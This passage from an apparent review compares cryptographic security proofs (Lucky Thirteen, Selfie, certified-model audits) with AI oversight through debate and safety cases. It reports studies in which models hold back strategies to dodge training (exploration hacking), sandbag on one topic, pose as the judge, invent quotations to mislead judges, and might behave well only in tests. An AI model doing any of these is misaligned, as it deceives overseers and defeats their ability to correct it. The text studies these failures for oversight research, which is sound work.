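Oversight also needs less from a hash function than secrecy needs from encryption. An eavesdropper can record messages today and decrypt them in ten years, but a collision helps a prover pass a check only if the prover finds it before the check ends.

But that record dates from when human researchers did the work and mostly published it. In oversight, the AI acting as prover may be the best cryptanalyst, and it has a reason to keep a discovery to itself. Even the developers' own discoveries took time to become public. According to the *New York Times* report, Anthropic had known of the elliptic-curve weakness since at least October, and the public warning came in December. *AI Research Into Cryptography Is Paused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since paused such research.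 The pause may slow attacks, but it also makes it less likely that someone will find the next weakness before a dishonest system does.

Guan's argument is therefore strong against using elliptic curves or new, specialised assumptions in oversight, and weaker against using ordinary hash functions. It supports rewinding better than it supports debate. Rewinding fails if files or network connections survive the reset, but an overseer can search her own machines for those, whereas she has no way to search for an algorithm that only the prover knows. Debate would also remove the need for a hash function, but it depends on an honest opponent, and she has less evidence that one exists than that SHA-256 is secure.

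## From a game's equilibrium to a trained model

A protocol can fail even if the problem it relies on is hard, its proof is correct and its honest parties are capable, because the system people run may not be the one in the theorem. With Bluetooth pairing, an engineer could find the difference by comparing the product with the proof. That comparison is much harder in AI oversight, because most of the theorems describe players who follow a certain strategy or have reached an equilibrium, while developers get their players by training a model. Training doesn't produce a written strategy that anyone could check against the theorem.

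### A timing difference in TLS

Even when programmers write every line themselves, a tiny departure from the protocol that was proven secure can be enough to break it. TLS, which protects card numbers in online purchases, sends data in records. In the versions common in the early 2010s, the sender often protected a record by attaching a MAC, adding padding to fill the last block, and encrypting the result in CBC mode. One byte of padding is 00, two bytes are 01 01, three are 02 02 02, and so on. The MAC doesn't cover the padding.

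Early versions of OpenSSL, a widely used implementation of TLS, skipped the MAC check when the padding was invalid, so they rejected those messages sooner. An attacker could alter a ciphertext, tell from the delay whether the padding was valid, and work out the message after many alterations. The designers of TLS 1.1 and 1.2 therefore told programmers to make padding failures and MAC failures look alike in both error message and timing.

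In *Tag Size Does Matter* (2011), Paterson, Ristenpart and Shrimpton proved that this way of protecting records keeps them secret and intact and hides their exact length. Their theorem requires a sound MAC and cipher, and tags that aren't too short. They found that with 80-bit tags, an attacker could tell an encrypted "YES" from an encrypted "NO". The theorem also assumes that all failures look alike, including in their timing.

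Programmers found that last condition hard to meet. If the padding is invalid, the receiver can't tell where the message ends, so it isn't clear which bytes to run the MAC on. The TLS standards advised treating the record as if it had no padding. This left a small timing difference, which the standards described as "not believed to be large enough to be exploitable".

AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in *Lucky Thirteen* in 2013. The attacker sends four blocks, which decrypt to 64 bytes, arranged so that the last block decrypts to the exclusive-or of the secret block he wants and a mask he chooses. The receiver removes any padding and a 20-byte tag, adds 13 bytes of header, and computes the MAC on the result. The hash function inside the MAC works in 64-byte chunks, and an input of 56 bytes takes one more step than one of 55.

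| Last bytes after decryption | Padding removed | Input to the MAC | Hash steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 byte | 56 bytes | 5 |
| 01 01, or longer valid padding | 2 bytes or more | 55 bytes or fewer | 4 |
| Anything else | None | 57 bytes | 5 |

If the error arrives slightly early, the last two bytes are almost certainly 01 01. The attacker combines them with his mask to get the last two bytes of the secret. He needs at most 2^16 masks to find these two bytes, and at most 2^8 for each further byte.

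A hash step takes less than a microsecond, so an attacker on the same local network has to repeat each attempt about 128 times to distinguish it from random delays. Every failed attempt ends the connection, so recovering a block takes about 2^23 (eight million) connections, and the secret has to appear in the same place in each one. But a malicious script in the victim's browser can open the connections and control where a login cookie falls, and the attacker then needs about 8,000 connections per byte of the cookie. Another team had noticed the same timing difference and dismissed it as too small to measure over a network.

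The attack doesn't contradict the 2011 proof, which Paterson co-wrote. It works only if the time the receiver takes depends on the padding, so the fault counts as an implementation departing from what the proof assumed, even though many of the programmers had followed the standards' advice. Patton and Shrimpton (2018), in *Partially Specified Channels*, found that the security of records in TLS 1.3, the next version, also depends on details that the standard leaves open. They addressed this by letting the adversary in the model choose those details.

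### A safety case for a trained debater

In debate, much more than the details depends on training. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a company would have to establish before relying on a model trained through debate. A safety case gives the reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. This one covers a slightly superhuman AI agent that does AI research inside the company. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper, and the company then resets the datacentre. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by faking results.

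The company trains the agent with a protocol such as prover-estimator debate and then defends four claims:

| Claim | Support from theory | Evidence still needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has brought the players close to a global equilibrium | A proof that players of realistic size can reach one | Signs that training has levelled off, and that the model hasn't avoided strategies that would pay well |
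| 2. Near that equilibrium, the agent is rarely wrong | A proof that debate approximates an exhaustive process in which human judgement settles every branch | Tests of human judges, of the AI model that imitates them, and of whether small errors change the result |
| 3. The error rate stays low after deployment | A bound on the harm done if training continues | Checks that updates are frequent and reach every copy |
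| 4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm | A calculation from the error rate | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage requires, and checks that separate runs can't coordinate |

The first claim is about a global equilibrium, but training works by small changes, so it can stop at a local one. At a local equilibrium, neither player gains from a small change of strategy, though a completely different strategy might do much better. As evidence that training could find a global equilibrium, Buhl and colleagues point out that computers can find one efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence because debates between language models are far larger. The proof for prover-estimator debate doesn't help much either, because it shows that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to find it.

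Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that they lack evidence that small errors leave the result intact, and they describe their view of the main obstacle to reaching a global equilibrium as "mostly a hunch". They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques.

### Strategies that the model avoids

The suspected obstacle is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying some strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never use a certain kind of counterargument, because he doesn't want people to know about it. His reward would level off, and the developers might conclude that he had learned all he could.

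Buhl and colleagues want an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards, but they don't know how to get one. One of the tests they suggest is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, she probably wasn't holding back. But her reward would also stay steady if Bob were holding back, which is a real possibility when both are copies of one model.

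Brown, Kirch and colleagues studied how well training corrects a model that starts out holding back. In their first experiment, a fixed model answered multiple-choice questions and lied on half of them, while a critic learned to say whether each answer was right. They had first trained the critic to accept lies about health, though it could answer those questions correctly itself. The judge penalised the critic only some of the times it accepted such a lie. When the judge did so 10% of the time, accepting a lie earned 0.9 on average and exposing it earned 1.

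Exposing lies was therefore the best strategy with every judge tested, and a theorem about optimal play would not distinguish between them. In training, however, the weaker the judge, the further a critic that had learned to accept lies lagged behind one that never had. Even with a perfect judge, the first critic caught only about 74% of health lies by the end of training, although it was still improving. The other had levelled off near 90% long before.

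In the second experiment, the researchers trained a model to answer everything wrongly, then had two copies of it debate. They instructed the copies to keep answering wrongly on health questions but to answer normally on everything else. Accuracy recovered quickly on the other topics but much more slowly on health, especially in longer debates. The debaters weren't colluding, since they agreed less on health questions than on others, and judges usually penalised their attempts to answer badly.

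Instead, the model's learning on other topics had stopped carrying over to health. Only about 14% of the training questions were about health, so the model got little direct practice on it. When Brown and colleagues raised that share to half, accuracy on health and on other topics recovered at the same rate. When they removed the instruction, training on other topics alone nearly restored accuracy on health.

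A model can therefore stay bad at something without fooling the judge. It may be enough that the model behaves differently in some situations and that those situations are rare in training. A developer who looked only at average accuracy could miss this, because a topic that makes up a small share of the questions barely affects the average. The experiments used small models answering quiz questions, and the researchers had introduced the bad behaviour themselves, so the results don't establish how likely a model is to start holding back on its own.

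### An attempt to train prover-estimator debate

Buhl and colleagues wrote with prover-estimator debate in mind. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the first attempt to train models to play it. The experiment used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice, the prover, defended a given answer by splitting her claim into parts, and Bob, the estimator, assigned a probability to each part. At the end of each debate, a much stronger commercial model checked the last claim several times and took a majority vote.

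Alice and Bob began as copies of a language model with one billion parameters, tiny by current standards. Training ran for up to 100 rounds, each with a batch of claims and three debates per claim. Bob's weights changed every round and Alice's every fifth round, so Alice's changed at most 20 times.

Neither player learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the errors in his probabilities rose and fell without a clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative. A standard measure of how far she had moved from the original model stayed almost flat, so training had barely changed her. Versions with three billion and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to run 120 rounds. In a sample debate, Alice's parts had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob's probabilities were all close to 50%.

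The measurements support a weaker conclusion than the abstract's claim that agents "converge to degenerate strategies" and exploit weaknesses in the estimator. The prover barely changed during training, so it hasn't converged to anything, and its occasional wins look more like luck than exploitation.

Guan and Hou also call the failure structural, not merely a result of insufficient scale, but they list the small models, limited computing power, shallow debates and noisy rewards among the likely causes. They didn't test for obfuscated arguments, the problem the protocol was designed to solve, and so observed none.

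The game they used for training also differed from the theorem's. In the theorem, Bob loses whatever Alice earns, but their Bob learned from the squared difference between the probability he gave each part and its correct label, 1 or 0. This requires someone to label the parts, but the protocol is meant for arguments whose parts nobody can feasibly label. The theorem's Bob only has to respond to an obfuscated argument by spreading his doubt so that Alice can't profit from it. Their Bob also gave a separate probability to each part, while the theorem requires one for every combination of parts.

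The experiment is therefore weak evidence against prover-estimator debate, but it does suggest that small models can't yet produce arguments coherent enough to train on. To fix this, Guan and Hou propose collecting well-formed arguments and training Bob on them before the two players compete.

### Training that worked

Simpler games have trained better. Kirchner and colleagues trained language models on Anil's prover-verifier game in 2024. According to Hammond and Adam-Day, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. But the equilibria of that game need not be valid proof systems, so good training results provide no guarantee. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that judges became four percentage points more accurate after debaters trained against each other, but did not improve when a single model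 trained to persuade them without an opponent.

The strongest favourable result is still the Gemini experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which training by debate, with a critic, raised peak accuracy on mathematics problems by about two percentage points over training without one. This closed about 45% of the gap to a model trained directly on the correct answers, which reached 77.3%.

With a critic, accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful than the two-point gain. Without one, Alice learned to insert remarks in which she posed as the judge or as Bob. She did this in about 90% of her answers by the time training was 30% complete, and her accuracy then fell while her reward kept rising. On problems with no answer key, developers couldn't see that fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

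The experiment also gives some evidence for the first claim in the safety case. Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice from throughout training against slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. After about 40% of training, neither player was clearly improving, and they weren't cycling through the same strategies. This fits a local equilibrium, but it doesn't rule out a very different strategy that would win, and there is reason to think Bob was missing one. When the researchers trained him on correct answers, he learned to tell good solutions from bad ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

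Bob's behaviour was also far from the honest play in the theorems. The usual instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he earned more when the judge rejected Alice's work, so he learned to quibble about the wording of the problem. When the researchers weakened the judge by limiting its reasoning and the length of its replies, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question, and the judge often believed him. Letting Alice reply nearly restored accuracy to its level with the stronger judge, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations.

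Alice's solutions improved anyway. That may be enough for a company that wants only the solutions, but the theorems rely on a different mechanism, in which the judge reaches the right verdict because an honest debater points out the error. Kenton and colleagues mention another group whose critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticisms even as the other player's answers became more accurate. They think debate training leads to judge hacking by default unless developers restrict the players.

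In another test, Kenton and colleagues told Alice to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and Alice ended up about as accurate as usual. Brown and colleagues found an instruction that was much harder to remove, probably in part because it applied to only one topic in a broad mixture. Kenton's instruction applied to every problem, so every update worked against it. A model with a secret aim would probably act on it only occasionally, which is closer to Brown's case. Kenton and colleagues call their test relatively mild.

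All this training used an AI judge, because people can't give verdicts at the speed training requires. Buhl's safety case also relies on an AI judge, and needs it to imitate people faithfully. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that it would. Human and AI judges chose between two statements about little-known technical subjects, before and after reading a debate between two copies of a stronger model. Human accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Results for the weaker AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance.

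Even the human result is modest, since guessing would give 50%. The starting point was low partly because the researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a mistaken belief about the subject. The debaters also hadn't been trained to win, which would have given them a reason to learn the judges' weaknesses. Carro and colleagues therefore measured how much judges gain from debaters who haven't learned those weaknesses.

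### When conditions change after training

Even a model that has reached the right equilibrium may behave differently once people use it. The questions may differ from those in training, or the model may have complied strategically during training and stop afterwards. More generally, training with a judge can't easily separate a model that answers honestly regardless of reward from one that gives whatever answers the judge rewards, because both score well as long as the judge rewards honesty.

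Debate training bases a model's reward on the judge's verdict. In the Gemini experiment, Bob's reward overrode his instructions to be honest. Debate training could therefore produce a model that has learned only to please the judge, and such a model might not stay honest once the judge is gone.

Buhl and colleagues' answer is to keep the judge. In their plan, every answer and action after deployment remains subject to debate, and the company keeps updating the model on the results. A model that only wants to please the judge would then have the same incentives as before. Suppose h is the most harm a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions between updates, T is the total number of decisions, and e is the error rate that debate training guarantees. The harm, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is then at most of the order of

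h × k × √T + h × e × T.

The first term covers the delay before an update corrects bad behaviour, and the second covers errors that debate never catches. With a million decisions, an update after every 100, and an error rate of 0.1%, the first term is 100,000h and the second is 1,000h, ignoring constant factors. The company could therefore lower the bound far more with more frequent updates than with a lower error rate. But the bound allows as much harm as 100,000 worst-case decisions, so it is reassuring only if the worst decision does very little damage.

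The fourth claim has a similar weakness, because an error rate is an average. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, 0.1% of actions are bad, and sabotage takes five bad actions in the same run. If errors occur independently, about 0.4% of runs contain at least five. A model that took five bad actions in every fifth run and none in the others would have the same error rate, but could sabotage 20% of runs. To rule this out, the company would have to limit the errors in each run as well as the average.

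Buhl and colleagues limit their safety case to settings where a few bad actions can't do much harm. If a single action can cause a disaster, updating the model afterwards is too late, and the third and fourth claims fail. They suggest holding the debate before the agent acts, on several candidate actions, so that the judge can reject the bad ones. This would catch any bad action that the judge can recognise with Bob's help, but a bad action would still go ahead if the judge were deceived about it.

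## How cryptographers responded and which remedies carry over to AI oversight

Cryptographers have argued since 2004 about how much assurance a security proof gives if attackers can still break the protocol. A company that relied on debate to check its models would face the same question, with far less experience of how proofs about debate fail.

### The dispute over security proofs

Koblitz and Menezes began the debate with a paper in the *Journal of Cryptology*. An accompanying *Editor's Note* (2007) classed it as a "position paper" and reported that some researchers thought it unsuitable for the journal. Koblitz and Menezes accept that a proof can rule out whole classes of attack and help designers find weak points. But they think the phrase "proof of security" suggests certainty to outsiders, who may then stop looking for flaws, so they would rather call such a proof an argument.

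One of Koblitz and Menezes's strongest cases concerns HMAC, a common way to build a message authentication code from a hash function. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for NMAC, a close relative. He estimated that, with the hash function SHA-1 and messages of up to 2^20 blocks, the proof guaranteed security up to about 2^60 queries by the attacker. The reduction used a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody knows how to find. Koblitz and Menezes pointed out that if the reduction may use such information, the hash function must also withstand attackers who have it. The guarantee then falls to at most 2^30 queries, or about a billion, which is too few to be useful. The soundness proof for prover-estimator debate needs similar care, because it relies on an estimator that exists but that nobody knows how to build.

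In another case, Krawczyk removed a safeguard because his proof didn't seem to need it. His 2005 protocol HMQV, a variant of the key agreement protocol MQV, left out a check on public keys that MQV had included to stop a known attack. The proof turned out to have flaws, and the attack worked against some versions of HMQV.

Goldreich (2006) replied in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* that the critics were blaming proofs for the faults of definitions. One early definition of secure encryption required only that an attacker be unable to find the secret key. A scheme that ignores the key and sends the message unencrypted provably meets that definition. Another required only that an attacker be unable to recover the whole message, which allows a scheme to encrypt just half of it. Goldreich's answer is to keep the proofs and improve the definitions. A designer's intuition is a poor substitute for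 proof because attackers do what designers don't expect.

Katz (2007), in *The Koblitz Controversy*, granted that the earlier papers "contained some valid points" but rejected their conclusions. Trevisan, in *The Swift-Boating of Modern Cryptography*, found it hard to see how lacking a proof could make a statement more likely to be correct. Wikström (2019), in *Anomalous Look at Provable Security*, defended simplified models. Suppose someone breaks one of two hard problems and proves this in zero knowledge, without revealing which. People then have reason to doubt signatures based on either problem, but the standard definition of a secure signature doesn't cover this loss of trust. Wikström would still leave trust out of the definition, because more realistic models would be harder to use and the assumptions would remain just as uncertain.

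Goldreich's reply doesn't fully answer the HMQV case, in which the designer removed a check because of an incorrect proof. But that case is a reason to keep safeguards that a proof doesn't require, not to give up proofs. Likewise, even if a theorem about debate gives an overseer good reason to use debate, it is a poor reason to stop monitoring what the model does.

### What the record of broken proofs can show

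Neither side has established how often security proofs fail. Koblitz and Menezes list ten major faulty proofs, seven of them from the leading conferences Crypto and Eurocrypt, and 35 further entries. Goldreich, in *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, calls such cases "unfortunate (and rare)", and he writes in his essay that schemes based on intuition have failed "way more often". He gives no figures for either claim. In another *Letter to the Editor of the Notices of the AMS*, Barak complains that Koblitz generalised from "a handful of anecdotes".

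To calculate a failure rate, we would need to know how many proofs people have published and how many of those anyone has checked. In 2018 alone, researchers posted 1,251 papers to the cryptography archive ePrint. When a proof holds up, usually nobody writes a paper to say so, which makes failures look more common than they are. But a faulty proof that nobody has checked looks the same as a sound one. The false theorem about OCB2 stood for 14 years. Koblitz and Menezes credit Mridul Nandi and his co-authors with finding a long list of errors, so the number of known failures depends partly on who checks the proofs.

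The errors varied widely in seriousness. Koblitz and Menezes describe the outcome of ten that Nandi and his co-authors found:

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|
| Someone repaired the proof or replaced it with a correct one | 4 |
| The repaired proof gives a weaker guarantee | 1 |
| The repaired proof needs a new kind of hash function, with no practical example | 1 |
| New attacks showed that the claimed level of security was wrong | 2 |
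| The scheme was completely insecure | 2 |

A count of causes would be even harder to interpret, and neither Koblitz and Menezes nor Goldreich offers a systematic one. The numbered lists in the critique contain 45 entries for faulty proofs, 13 for inadequate definitions and 11 for doubtful assumptions. This doesn't show that faulty proofs are the most common cause, because a careful reader can find a wrong step in a proof, whereas a gap in a definition usually stays hidden until somebody thinks of an attack it leaves out.

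People also disagree about why particular schemes broke. In *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* (2010), Lipton blamed the failure of one signature scheme on a proof that ignored the internal structure of the mathematical group it used. On that account, the proof rested on an unrealistic assumption. One of the scheme's designers replied in the comments that the attack doesn't need that structure and that the proof contained a bug.

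### Richer adversary models

After an attack, cryptographers often add the attacker's missing ability to the model, as they did twice with SSH. Software can now find some of these gaps before an attacker does. Dax (2025) notes in *Advancing Security Protocol Verification* that proofs often treat hash functions as perfect. Dax describes weaker hash functions and extends Tamarin, a program that analyses models of protocols, to try each of them automatically. Tamarin then rediscovered known attacks and found new ones. The dissertation also presents the first formal analysis of SPDM, a widely used industry standard, and reveals a severe flaw in how SPDM authenticates the parties. Both the standard and its reference software now include the proposed fixes.

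Some of an attacker's abilities are hard to model usefully. An attacker may learn part of a key from a device's timing or power use, and theorems about such leaks typically assume a limit on how much is leaked, such as half of the key's bits. Koblitz and Menezes object that nobody can be sure the limit holds, because the amount leaked depends on the hardware and on how close the attacker can get. A theorem about debate could make a similar assumption, for example that a manipulative debater changes at most one verdict in ten. Even if the theorem were correct, the overseer would still need evidence that no debater can change more than that.

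### Machine-checked proofs

Computers can check the steps of a proof more reliably than a hurried conference reviewer. In an early attempt in 2006, researchers reported that a 14,800-line program had proved the security of a simple signature scheme. The result disappointed Koblitz and Menezes because the program's argument contained no real reduction from breaking the scheme to solving the underlying problem.

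Bhargavan and colleagues later went much further, checking a working implementation of TLS 1.2, about 5,000 lines long, and its security properties. Their proofs didn't cover timing attacks, so they couldn't rule out an attack like Lucky Thirteen.

Overseers could use such proofs for the ordinary software around an AI system, such as the code that resets a prover or picks questions at random. A proof that the reset code works would rule out one way for a prover to keep information between questions. But it wouldn't show that the people answering the questions judge well, and the Lean formalisation of doubly-efficient debate doesn't show this either.

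### TLS 1.3 and the Selfie attack

For most earlier protocols, the proof came after the design. *Searching for Selfie in TLS 1.3 with the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer* (Bhandary, Zieglar and Nicholas, 2021) notes that researchers analysed TLS 1.3 while others were still developing it. Several teams wrote proofs by hand or with software, and designers could change the protocol in response.

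One of the researchers involved describes the results in *Selfie's Reflections on Formal Verification for TLS 1.3* (2019). The teams concentrated on the kinds of attack that had done the most damage to earlier versions. Some proved that attacks such as Logjam and Triple Handshake would fail even if a server ran TLS 1.2 and TLS 1.3 side by side. The designers also removed many old options, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the proofs and how much from the simpler protocol.

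In March 2019, less than a year after the final version came out, Drucker and Gueron, in *Selfie*, described an attack that the proofs had missed. TLS 1.3 lets two machines identify each other with a secret key they already share, instead of certificates. Suppose Alice and Bob share such a key, and each can act as either client or server. The attack works as follows:

1. Alice, as client, opens a connection to Bob.
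2. An attacker on the network sends her messages back to her.
3. Alice's own server program receives them. It has the right key, so it replies correctly.
4. The attacker passes the reply to Alice's client, which concludes that it is talking to Bob.

The attacker never learns the key and can't read the messages. But if Alice was sending Bob a backup of her files, she now has two copies on her own machine and believes that one is on Bob's.

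The researcher explains why two of his team's own models missed this attack. One model defined authentication incorrectly, because it accepted any party that held the right key, even Alice herself. The other model unrealistically assumed that honest parties would share each key between only one client and one server, although the TLS 1.3 standard had no such rule.

He considers the practical risk very small, because a client that receives its own messages will usually treat them as corrupt and disconnect. That is a fair point about a browser and a web server, which send each other different kinds of messages. It is less reassuring for the networks Drucker and Gueron had in mind, where the machines are peers and may all accept the same requests.

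Drucker and Gueron suggest including both parties' identities in each session, much like Lowe's repair of the Needham-Schroeder protocol. For TLS 1.3, they also recommend using certificates together with the shared key, or limiting each key to one client and one server. They published an extended model that states the extra assumptions. *On the Concrete Security of TLS 1.3 PSK Mode*, by Davis, Diemert and colleagues, has since given the first tight proofs for connections that use shared keys.

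The development of TLS 1.3 supports designing a protocol and analysing it at the same time. The teams were good at ruling out attacks they already knew about. But they missed an attack that reflects messages back to their sender, even though the technique was old, because nobody had considered whether a party might be communicating with itself.

### Certified AI models that fail in use

A similar gap has already appeared in cryptographic proofs about AI models. Suppose an insurance company uses a secret model to decide claims, and an auditor wants to know whether the model is accurate. The company can commit to the model cryptographically and give a zero-knowledge proof that the model scores well on the auditor's test data. The commitment stops the company from switching models later.

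*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a company that sees the test data first can get a bad model certified. The company prepares training data that makes the model behave well on the auditor's examples and differently elsewhere. It can then train the model honestly on that data, so a proof of correct training doesn't prevent the attack. In one attack, a model scored over 99% in the audit but under 30% on new examples of the same kind. In another, a model treated men and women almost equally in the audit, but in use its decisions depended almost entirely on sex. The attacks could work even if the company knew only part of the test data, and standard statistical comparisons of the training and test data didn't reliably reveal them.

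Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three of those six are vulnerable only if the auditor uses data the company already knows, a practice the schemes' designers had suggested or allowed. The cryptography in these schemes works, but the definition of what to prove is at fault, because the theorems concern one fixed set of examples while the auditor cares about future customers.

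The repair changes the order of events. The company commits to its model, the auditor then draws fresh test examples, and only after that does the company prove how the model performed. If the auditor wants an error rate of at most t, the model passes if its error rate on n test examples is at most t + δ. The probability that a model with a true error rate above t + 2δ passes is at most about

2e^(−2nδ²).

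With 10,000 examples and δ = 2%, this is about 0.07%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% can therefore be confident that a passing model's rate is at most 9%. Lowering that limit to 7% takes 40,000 examples. The auditor can't reuse the examples for the next model, because the company may have learned them in the first audit.

The requirement that the prover commit before the verifier chooses her questions carries over well to AI oversight, and Chen and colleagues' protocol for robust computations already includes it. But the guarantee covers only questions drawn in the same way as the test examples. If an AI system can tell a test from real use, it can behave well in the test and badly in real use without any change to its weights. Unlike an insurer's auditor, who can sample last year's claims, AI overseers have no sample of the situations in which a future system might do harm.

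### How an overseer's position differs

An overseer has some advantages that cryptographers lack. An AI developer can save a copy of a model, put it in thousands of invented situations, study its internal workings, and restore it between questions, while the people who run TLS servers can't examine an attacker's mind or return him to an earlier state. If a test reveals bad behaviour, the developer can retrain the model or decline to use it. Developers can also train a model to attack their own protocol, as Brown and colleagues did with models that hold back.

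But training can also turn a model into a more thorough attacker. A model in training can stumble on a weakness that a human attacker would have to suspect before looking for it. Suppose a certain phrase persuades the judge to accept a false answer, and the model happens to use it once in 10,000 debates. In a million debates it does so about 100 times, and each time training makes the phrase more likely. The Gemini model that learned to pose as the judge may have found that trick this way. Retraining a model against a test can make matters worse if the model learns to pass the test without losing the bad behaviour.

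Cryptographers also have a clearer goal. They needed several attempts to define secure encryption, but they could recognise a bad definition by finding a scheme that satisfied it and obviously leaked the message. Lipton recalls a 1976 talk about a project to prove that an operating system's core, thousands of lines of code, could not leak information. The speaker wrote the formula his team hoped to prove within two years. Lipton proved it at the blackboard because it was true of every possible program, which meant that proving it would not show the system was secure.

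Overseers could test their definitions the same way, by looking for a harmful system that satisfies them. Many definitions would fail, since a program can be correct and still contain a hidden security hole. Such cases are harder to rule out than they were for encryption, because people disagree about which uses of an AI system's freedom are harmful.

Outside scrutiny is the remedy AI oversight has had least of. In a paper about verifying software, Lipton and two colleagues argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because other people check it, teach it and use it in their own work. Lipton adds in *Breaking Provably Secure Systems* that many cryptographic theorems don't get this attention. Several independent teams studied TLS 1.3 before its release, and it still contained a flaw. Far fewer outsiders have tried to break the debate protocols. Nobody tried to train models for prover-estimator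 debate until Guan and Hou did in 2026. The lack of known breaks is therefore weak evidence that these protocols are safe.

Developers could publish trained debaters and judges and pay outsiders to try to defeat them. Cryptographers can let anyone attack a published cipher for years because the cipher stays the same. But developers who train a new model every few months would have to keep inviting attacks, since a judge that withstood one debater may not withstand the next.
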